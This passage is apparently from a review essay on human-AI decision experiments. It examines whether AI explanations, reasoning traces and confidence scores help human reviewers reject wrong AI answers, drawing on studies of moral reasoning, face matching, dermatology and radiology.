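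Showing people arguments on both sides led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers and also raised acceptance of right ones. Palod and colleagues call this the only display that improved both figures, but the summary of the trace also improved both, by less. People who saw both sides judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw the trace. If the AI were more accurate, people who saw the trace would have higher overall accuracy, but people who saw both sides would still reject more of the AI's errors.

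The samples are too small to give much confidence in these results. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about seven judgements, or roughly one standard error. The trace's effect on right answers is about two standard errors, without adjusting for each person making several judgements. The experiment justifies testing two-sided arguments on more people, but it doesn't establish that they work.

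Before each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Those who claimed to know the solution at once judged 80.0% of answers correctly when they saw the answer alone, and 61.5% when they saw arguments on both sides. Those who thought they might solve it given time did better with the arguments, judging 64.0% correctly, compared with 47.4% for the answer alone. These subgroups are small, but if the pattern held up, reviewers who can do the task themselves would be better off without the arguments.

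Participants also said whether each rationale had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they called the rationale helpful, but only 35.6% when they called it unhelpful. Their judgments were less accurate when they called the rationale helpful, with 55.8% correct compared with 66.7%. An organisation that picks its display by asking reviewers what they find helpful could easily pick the most persuasive one.

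### Flaws that people notice and flaws that they miss

An explanation that contradicts itself can help people notice that the AI's answer is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, about Brazil, began by answering yes, then put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a self-contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The researchers did not choose which explanations contradicted themselves, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

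In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in the AI's reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one image with a short moral scenario, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or had one of three flaws: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Workers then said whether the reasoning contained an error and how far they agreed with the verdict.

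| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Workers who saw flawed reasoning but missed the flaw agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who saw sound reasoning (4.08). Those who noticed the flaw agreed less (3.30). Missing steps are a particular problem because they are also the most common flaw in practice. Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of cases when they examined unedited reasoning from six AI models.

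The researchers also varied the tone. Words like "definitely" and "obvious" cut the share of workers who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%, but did not change their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system. These percentages seem to combine cases with sound and flawed reasoning, since workers reported errors in about 58% of the flawed cases alone. If so, part of the drop could be due to fewer false alarms. Park and colleagues showed everyone some reasoning, so they could not test whether people would have judged the verdicts better without it.

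An AI's explanation can harm a reviewer's judgement even when its recommendation is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) gave 160 people an AI's advice with explanations, some of them incorrect. People who saw incorrect explanations alongside correct advice picked up faulty ways of reasoning about the task and did worse when they later worked without the AI. Withholding the explanations after that point would not restore the reviewer's earlier judgement.

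Text may raise confidence whatever it contains, though the evidence for this is weaker. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this with forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, using two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as judges instead of people. The models estimated how far off each forecast was and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.81 when they saw only figures, 3.95 when they also saw a written explanation, and 3.90 when the explanation belonged to a different week's forecast. Neither text made them significantly more accurate. The rise with the mismatched text was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), and in a related experiment, adding an explanation to the same figures did not raise confidence significantly.

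Explanations had a larger effect when the researchers corrupted the forecasting system's inputs, which made its forecasts unreliable. The judges flagged 30% of these forecasts when they saw no explanation and 15% when they saw one. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the explanations made strange inputs sound normal. The result doesn't directly show how human reviewers would behave, but it gives organisations that use one AI to check another some reason to test what they show the checker.

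### When a rationale makes checking cheaper

The most important evidence on the other side comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people can avoid accepting wrong recommendations. People weigh effort against what they stand to gain, as in the model in *When Thinking Pays Off*, and an explanation helps when it makes checking much easier.

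A simple inequality captures the idea. Let p be the probability that the reviewer gives to the AI being right, B the value of a correct decision to the reviewer, and c the effort of the cheapest way to check. If checking always reveals the truth, accepting the recommendation is worth pB and checking is worth B − c. Checking is worthwhile when

c < (1 − p)B

So a rationale changes what a reviewer does only if it lowers c below this threshold. On an easy task, c is already low and people check without help. If the task is hard and the rationale is just as hard to follow, c stays high and people accept the recommendation with or without it.

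Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze, with a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, and others as written directions ("left, up, right, up"). When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

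On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong exits. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. Written directions were no better than the recommendation alone at any size, presumably because following them took about as much work as solving the maze. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

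People also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If the AI errs on a fifth of the mazes, perfect checking adds an average of 10 cents a maze at the higher rate. At the lower rate it adds a fifth of a cent, which is hardly enough to justify a long look at a 50-by-50 grid.

These mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations. A line that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves the exit is correct, and no such line exists for a wrong exit. But highlighted words in a beer review prove nothing about the review as a whole, and a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. In Stanford HAI's article about the experiments, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few techniques that make checking an explanation much easier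 than doing the task, and suggests they may need to build some.

The idea that people check an AI's answer more when checking takes less effort fits several of the other results. The workers in Park and colleagues' study caught far more contradictions than missing steps. A contradiction is easier to spot because both halves of it are on the page, while noticing a missing step requires the reader to work out what should have been there. The results for links in Kim and colleagues' study also fit, although participants spent more time on the questions when they had links. Participants who saw only Theta's answer had no real way to check it, and the links gave them one.

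Vasconcelos and colleagues reinterpret Bansal's results in the same way. They suggest that the reviews were too easy for highlights to save any effort, and that the LSAT arguments were too difficult to be worth checking. Participants' descriptions of their own methods give this some support. Among those who described using the rationales, 17% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning about reviews, but only 2% did so for the LSAT.

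But this explains only why the rationales did not help. People who ignore a rationale because it takes too much effort to check should do as well as people who never saw it. In Bansal's beer and LSAT tasks and in Kim's experiment, though, people who saw rationales did worse when the AI was wrong. A rationale may also raise p, the reviewer's belief that the AI is right, which makes checking seem less worthwhile. In Kim's experiment, people were indeed more confident in their final answers when a wrong answer came with an explanation. Written directions through a maze don't make the AI seem right in this way, which may be why they did no harm.

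Palod's reasoning traces fit less well, because they increased acceptance only of right answers. The participants supposedly could not solve the problems, so traces that merely raised their trust should have increased acceptance of wrong answers too. Some participants may have followed the traces well enough to recognise sound reasoning, even on problems they could not have solved alone. The result could also be chance, given the size of the groups.

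A rationale that takes more work to use can sometimes be better at getting people to check. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which people received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full one or a partial one. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, which left more of the work to the reader, reduced overreliance. Perhaps this is because people have to think about a partial explanation to get anything from it but can skim a full one.

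Designers can judge a type of rationale by whether reviewers can quickly tell good examples from bad ones. Reviewers can do this with a route through a maze, and perhaps with a quotation they can compare with a claim. They can't do it with an argument that would seem just as convincing if the recommendation were wrong, so designers could reasonably hide such arguments.

### Findings across the wider literature

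*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI explained its recommendations made no significant difference. This agrees with Bansal's finding on overall accuracy and is evidence against the idea that explanations generally improve team performance. Explanations could still do harm in some cases, because overall performance can hide opposite effects, as it did in Bansal's experiments.

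*Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Romeo and Conti concluded that explanations often make users more accepting of a system without making decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. Both very technical and very simple explanations could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Romeo and Conti see more promise in designs that get users to verify the AI's output.

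## Experiments that add or remove the confidence score

A confidence score seems safer to show reviewers than a rationale because it contains no argument that could persuade them of a wrong answer.

### What a calibrated score can and cannot do

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it scores at 90% are correct. A reviewer with calibrated scores can rely on the AI where it is more accurate than they are, and on their own judgement elsewhere. The AI's overall accuracy alone doesn't help them choose, because it is the same figure for every case.

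Besides being calibrated, useful confidence scores have to be higher, on the whole, for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that is right on 88% of cases could give every case a score of 88% and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use those scores to decide which cases to check.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score only indicates how often the AI is right across a group of cases. If 100 answers each have such a score of 90%, about ten of them will be wrong, and the score can't show which ones. To find them, the reviewer needs other information, such as their own knowledge or the evidence.

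Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no cases with calibrated confidence scores of 99%, 90% or 60%. The reviewer is right on 80% of the cases at each score, independently of the AI. When the two disagree, the reviewer does best by siding with the AI at 99% and 90% and keeping their own answer at 60%.

| AI's score | Cases | AI errors | AI errors missed by an unaided reviewer | AI errors missed by a reviewer using the scores |
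|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 90% | 300 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| 60% | 200 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 | 23 | 51 |

The scores cut the reviewer's total errors from 200 to 75, fewer than the 115 the AI makes alone. But they more than double the number of AI errors the reviewer misses, which now include all of the AI's confident errors. Agarwal and colleagues found that real reviewers also tend to put in less effort after a confident prediction, so they may do worse than this reviewer, who uses the scores perfectly.

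### Better-matched trust, but no better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) was an early test of whether people use scores this way. In the study, 72 online workers predicted whether people in 1994 American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and, for each one, how many people in ten who shared it earned that much.

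After 20 practice profiles, participants judged 40 more. For each one, they made their own prediction first, then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Some participants also saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people. The researchers had checked these scores for calibration. They drew equal numbers of profiles from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. On this mix, the AI was right 75% of the time, and participants alone were right 65% of the time.

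Participants trusted the AI more when they could see that its confidence was high. Those who saw the score switched to the AI's prediction much more often when the score was above 80%, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. The same pattern appeared even when participants had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its prediction. But showing the scores did not make the final decisions more accurate.

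Zhang and colleagues think this was because the same profiles were hard for both people and the AI. When the AI was confident, people usually agreed with it anyway, so the score could change few decisions. When the AI was unsure, people had good reason to doubt it, but their own predictions were no better. People were less accurate than the AI on average in every confidence band, so there was no group like the 60% group in the example above, where the reviewer is the better judge.

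The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by using an AI that ignored marital status, the most informative attribute, and telling them so. This did not significantly change how often they relied on the AI. But this AI was almost as accurate as the one that used marital status (83% compared with 84% in separate tests), so knowing marital status was probably only a small advantage.

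With only nine people for each combination of displays, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The extra switching at high confidence suggests that people accepted more of the AI's confident errors, but we can't tell how many more because Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for its right and wrong predictions.

People may also pay less attention to the score when they have other information to rely on. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, reports that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the quality of its explanation changed this substantially.

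### Scores that are wrong or hard to interpret

Many AI systems have poorly calibrated confidence scores. Language models in particular are often overconfident, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how they put uncertainty into words.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how miscalibrated confidence scores affect people's decisions. The 126 participants identified the city in a photograph from three options, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

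People wrongly adopted the overconfident AI's suggestions at a rate of 41%, compared with 28% for the calibrated AI. The overconfident AI improved their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and the calibrated one by 11.9. The underconfident AI improved it by only 6.5 points, because people rejected more of its correct suggestions. Only 26% of those who worked with the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence scores were too high.

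In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the scores were too high or too low, and gave them feedback on practice tasks. This time 74% of the overconfident AI's users recognised that its scores were too high. They adopted fewer wrong suggestions, but they also came to distrust its predictions in general and rejected more of the right ones, so their overall results did not improve.

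With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for a biased score. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's judgement of which colour of dots was most numerous, along with its confidence score. Participants said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately found out if it was. The colours were equally numerous, so participants could judge the AI's answers only by the score. People with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten of 50 rounds and 19% in the last ten. When high confidence instead meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

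These were very favourable conditions. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect user could have been correct 97% of the time. Users also got feedback instantly, whereas a reviewer of insurance claims or medical scans may not find out for months, if ever, whether the AI was right.

Reviewers may also misunderstand what a score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A reviewer who believes this will check the highest-scoring answers least.

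Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults, using labels, percentages, and source links with confident or doubtful wording. These had small effects on people's impressions of a chatbot, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether its answer was correct. Each person rated a single example and made no decision, so the experiment is weak evidence about how reviewers would behave.

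More detailed scores do not seem to solve the problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, shading on the words with high uncertainty, or no uncertainty information. Those who saw none were right 65.7% of the time, and the other groups were right between 61.7% and 64.8% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

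The displays did change how people worked. Shading the uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. When each step had a score, people searched the web on 25% of questions, down from 34%, perhaps because they felt they could judge the answer from the scores alone. Relying on the scores would be a poor substitute for checking, since they came from the model itself and such scores often stay high when the answer is wrong.

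The exact wording of a confidence statement can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while a more impersonal statement of uncertainty had less effect. An organisation that wants to put scores into words would have to test its phrases on its own reviewers.

### Effects on the reviewer's own confidence

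The AI's confidence may also change how sure reviewers are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people each make 120 income predictions much like those in Zhang's experiment. Participants did the first 40 alone, the next 40 with an AI, and the last 40 alone. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, and its confidence averaged about 80%. Without its help, participants were right about 64% of the time.

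Participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the AI's while they worked with it. Most of this shift remained in the last round, when they no longer had the AI. The shift was smaller among participants who learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and in the last round their confidence no longer differed significantly from where it had started.

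Participants always gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's for that case, so the shift must have come from scores they had seen on earlier cases. Asking for a reviewer's judgement first therefore doesn't protect it from the influence of AI scores on previous cases.

The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that people were copying the AI's confidence. Nobody completed all three rounds without seeing it, and most participants started out less confident than the AI, so a general rise in confidence with practice would look the same. Li and colleagues point out that some people who had been more confident than the AI became less so. But this could happen without copying, because people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when measured again.

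Some evidence also points to an effect on individual cases. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Some of this gap may arise because harder cases make both people and the AI less sure. Explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change people's overall confidence.

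A reviewer's confidence affects whether they keep their own answer when the AI recommends a different one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation.

An increase in the reviewer's confidence without an increase in accuracy matters even more if the organisation uses that confidence to decide which cases need a second opinion. Suppose a reviewer is right on 64% of cases and typically feels 70% sure, and any case where the reviewer feels less than 75% sure goes to a second person. Most cases then get a second opinion. If working alongside a confident AI makes the reviewer typically feel 80% sure, most cases no longer get one, although the reviewer is no more accurate.

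The 2025 experiment partly supports this worry. At the start, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but in the later rounds this relationship had almost disappeared. In one version, the computer used the answer of whichever party was more confident. The joint decisions were less accurate for participants whose confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy (a correlation of −0.43 between calibration error and joint accuracy).

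### Face matching

Someone who checks passports has to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Face recognition software can help by computing a *similarity score* and reporting a match if the score is above a set threshold. A match just above the threshold is more likely to be wrong than one far above it, so the score can serve as a measure of confidence, although it isn't a calibrated probability. The software can show the checker the score, the result, or both.

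A verdict shown without a confidence score can influence people even when it is uninformative. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. One group saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or by another human. The researchers had arranged the labels so that each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half.

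| Label on the pair | Different people judged to be the same | Same person judged to be different |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 30% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 28% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 34% |

These figures imply that people erred on 29.5% of pairs with a wrong label, 24.5% with no label and 22.5% with a right one. This is overreliance in the strict sense, though the effect is fairly small. Labels from the computer and from the human had equal influence, although volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces.

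Howard and colleagues measured people's ability to tell faces apart separately from how much similarity they required before answering "same". The labels had no clear effect on ability but changed how much similarity people required. So the volunteers apparently still looked at the faces properly, but tended to follow the label when they were unsure. A reviewer who does this will tend to repeat the software's mistakes on the pairs where an independent look would be most useful.

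Confidence scores can affect what people think they see without affecting what they decide. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a robber's face with three candidates that software had supposedly found, with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 in random order. People rated the candidate with the 98 most similar to the robber, at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.58 for the 90 and 3.20 for the 84.

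The confidence scores made no difference to whom participants identified. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with a score of 98, 31.8% the candidate with 90, and 33.6% the candidate with 84. In a second task, random biographical details had a much larger effect, and 51.2% of those who picked someone chose the man with a record of similar crimes. That task used different faces, so it is hard to say whether biographical details are generally more persuasive than confidence scores.

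The candidates were presumably all innocent, so the 74% of participants who picked one in the first task were wrong. The scores may have contributed to these errors, since even an 84 sounds like a good match. Stewart and Kukucka had no group without scores, so they could compare the effects of different scores but could not measure the effect of showing scores at all.

*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on removing the score. Participants judged 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which showed different people, to reflect how rare impostors are in real life. They judged each pair first unaided, then with real face recognition software that they knew had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. In one experiment, 54 people saw the similarity score, rescaled so that anything above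 0.5 was a match. In the next, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch".

Both displays improved people's ability to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones by about the same amount. But people who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match", so they made more errors on mismatched pairs. At a border, this kind of error lets an impostor through. The tendency appeared within the first 40 pairs, even in the judgements people made before they saw the verdict on that pair.

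People who saw the score gained a lot of confidence when it was far from the threshold and little when it was close. On matching pairs, the correlation between the score and their change in confidence was 0.68. It was −0.11 for people who saw only the verdict, who gained as much confidence from a borderline match as from an obvious one. They ended up overconfident on the pairs where the software was least certain. Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing the score.

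This evidence is limited because the researchers tested the two displays in consecutive experiments and didn't randomly assign people to one or the other. A third group of 111 people, who never saw software output, leaned towards "match" about as much as the verdict-only group did before seeing each verdict. The score may therefore have reduced a lean people already had, and the verdict alone may not have created one. The software also made no mistakes on these faces, so the experiments can't show whether the score would have helped people catch a mistake.

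Still, the result makes sense, because without scores a doubtful recommendation looks the same as a certain one. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "match". Suppose the reviewer in the example at the start of this section sees the AI's recommendations without their scores. The AI is right on 88.5% of cases and the reviewer on 80%, so the reviewer's best policy is to side with the AI in every disagreement. All 115 of the AI's errors then get through, compared with 51 when the reviewer sees the scores and 23 when the reviewer sees nothing from the AI. The reviewer's total errors rise to 115, from 75 with the scores.

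Few real reviewers would defer so completely, but a designer who hides only the score could easily make the AI's influence worse. A list of suspects poses the same problem, because the software has already picked out everyone on it as a possible match. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, as some fingerprint examiners have proposed for their own lists. This would stop people from favouring the top score, but it would also make a weak candidate look as plausible as a strong one. Alternatively, they suggest revealing the scores after the reviewer has recorded a decision, and documenting any change to that decision. The software could also withhold its verdict on a single pair of faces until then.

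## Experiments with physicians

The experiments described so far mostly involved people with no special training in the task. Many real reviewers are experts, who might be able to use an AI's sound reasons and reject its unsound ones. Researchers have tested this with doctors, and their results conflict.

### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kinds of AI assistance on lay people and on physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them.

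Each participant saw one of four displays. The basic display gave the AI's recommendation and confidence score. The others offered a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the AI, three similar images, or a short written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the AI's diagnosis and asked it to explain that diagnosis, so when the AI was wrong, GPT-4V produced an argument for the wrong answer.

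People were right on 69.7% of images without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how much each display changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

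Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. For every display, the loss was about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. We would expect this if the richer displays led people to follow the AI more often without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The losses probably exceed the gains because people who are right 70% of the time have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

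Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right on five images out of six. At these rates, over 1,000 images, they would remove about 112 errors where the AI is right and add about 35 where it is wrong, while the basic display would remove about 72 and add about 24. As in the first section's invented example, people became more accurate overall but accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Written explanations would give higher overall accuracy than the basic display if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, so an organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would almost always choose them.

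There is reasonably good evidence that written explanations made people's errors depend more on the AI's errors. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 34.5 points with written explanations and 23.2 with the basic display, a significant difference (p = 0.032). But neither the extra gain when the AI was right nor the extra loss when it was wrong was significant on its own, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

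Lay people seemed unable to judge the quality of the written explanations, which three dermatologists rated. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people gained roughly 9 points more from written explanations than from similar images, and 11 more than from heat maps. GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited ambiguous ones. In one case the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which a lay person could easily agree with after looking at the mole.

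### Primary care physicians

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases, without patient history, and typed their three most likely diagnoses for each. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI's help and about 33% of the time with it. With the AI's help, their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time.

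Written explanations helped the physicians least. The accuracy of their first diagnosis rose by 25.8 points with the basic display, 21.6 with heat maps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with written explanations. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), an MIT News article, reports that clinicians performed best with a prediction and no explanation. This holds for the first diagnosis, but the difference between the basic display and written explanations was not statistically significant. When all three diagnoses are counted, heat maps produced the largest gain.

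When the AI was wrong, none of the displays changed the physicians' accuracy much, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects physicians from bad advice. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while novices may treat it as part of the evidence.

That is plausible, but accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to the AI's mistakes here. When physicians are right on only about one case in nine, wrong advice can't lower their accuracy much. They can also replace their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's, which leaves their accuracy unchanged. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is psoriasis, the AI says Lyme disease, and it is really pityriasis rosea. A physician who switches to Lyme disease is still wrong but no longer disagrees with the AI, and that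 disagreement might have prompted someone to look again. A better test would count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

The physicians also seem to have resisted good advice. When the AI was right, they put its answer first at most about 42% of the time, even assuming that all their correct first diagnoses came on those cases. They may have been reluctant to follow the AI in general, rather than good at spotting its mistakes. A reviewer whom the AI doesn't influence can still be a weak check on it. The physicians' first diagnosis may have been right on only 11.5% of the cases the AI got wrong, though they would presumably do better with a real patient.

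The two groups did different tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of expertise. The physicians are better compared with a further 320 medical students, who did the same task as they did. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they got some cases right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. This is some evidence that expertise helps, though the effects are modest.

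However, each participant saw only two or three cases that the AI got wrong, and this measure ignores what people would have decided alone. The second flaw also affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate without the AI (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). Less skilled people would be more likely to meet the definition of deferential even if the AI did not influence them, although the researchers may be right to conclude that the people who most need help are the most easily misled.

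Written explanations may have one advantage for physicians. The correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, and this benefit held even when the AI was wrong. When lay people received wrong advice, written explanations made their confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. If a hospital sends cases to a second doctor when the first is unsure, confidence that tracks accuracy could be more useful than a few points of accuracy. But the correlation seems to compare a few dozen physicians with one another, so it may mean that better diagnosticians were more confident, not that each physician knew which of their own diagnoses were doubtful.

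The experiments can't isolate the effect of the confidence score, because every recommendation came with a score, a rationale, or both. Xu and colleagues mention the score only when describing the basic display. If the other displays left it out, its absence could explain some of the differences between their results and those of the basic display.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both experiments, some participants judged each image without the AI's output, then again with it. Others saw the output first, then reconsidered after the software hid it. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, although only the first group could still see the output. This suggests that hiding the output after a reviewer has seen it does not restore an independent judgement.

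More people were deferential when the AI's output came first. Among lay people, the share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, when the AI's output included written explanations. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 points amounts to three or four people.

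The groups were too small to support Xu and colleagues' claim that this is clear evidence for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Still, the physicians' apparent resistance to wrong advice came from the condition in which they diagnosed first, so a designer who relies on that resistance has some reason to keep that order.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

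*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reported results more favourable to written explanations. The experiment recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4 output as a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with comments on each, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis.

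Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were more accurate than those working alone (by 12.2 points), those who saw lists (by 9.7 points), and those who saw short answers (by 7.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. It gives ranges because the researchers separated cases with correct explanations from cases with incorrect ones.

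| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Compared with short answers, step-by-step explanations increased radiologists' agreement with right diagnoses but did not reduce their agreement with wrong ones, so these figures don't show that the explanations helped them catch mistakes. Similarly, Palod found that reasoning traces increased acceptance only of right answers. The explanations apparently did no harm, which is still a better result than the one for lay people looking at moles.

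Part of the gain in accuracy came from GPT-4 itself, which got one more case right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a short answer. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step explanations had no significant benefit. A different analysis found a significant benefit after adjusting statistically for GPT-4's correctness. The short answers also averaged 63 words and sometimes restated the evidence, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare answers with reasons to answers without them.

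The list of five was the worst format when GPT-4 was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. This does not necessarily conflict with Palod's tentative finding that arguments on both sides help people reject wrong answers, because a ranked list may not argue against its first choice. In Spitzer and colleagues' example, the comments on the lower-ranked diagnoses mostly explain why they are less likely, which strengthens the case for the top one. GPT-4's first diagnosis was also wrong on seven cases in this format, compared with four in the step-by-step format, and some of the additional errors may have been especially convincing.

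The radiologists might have done better by deferring more to GPT-4, since it was more accurate alone than any of the groups. Spitzer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made very little difference if they saw them afterwards. If this holds generally, requiring doctors to make their own diagnosis first would protect their independence partly by making the AI less useful to them.

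### Chest X-rays and true but misleading reasons

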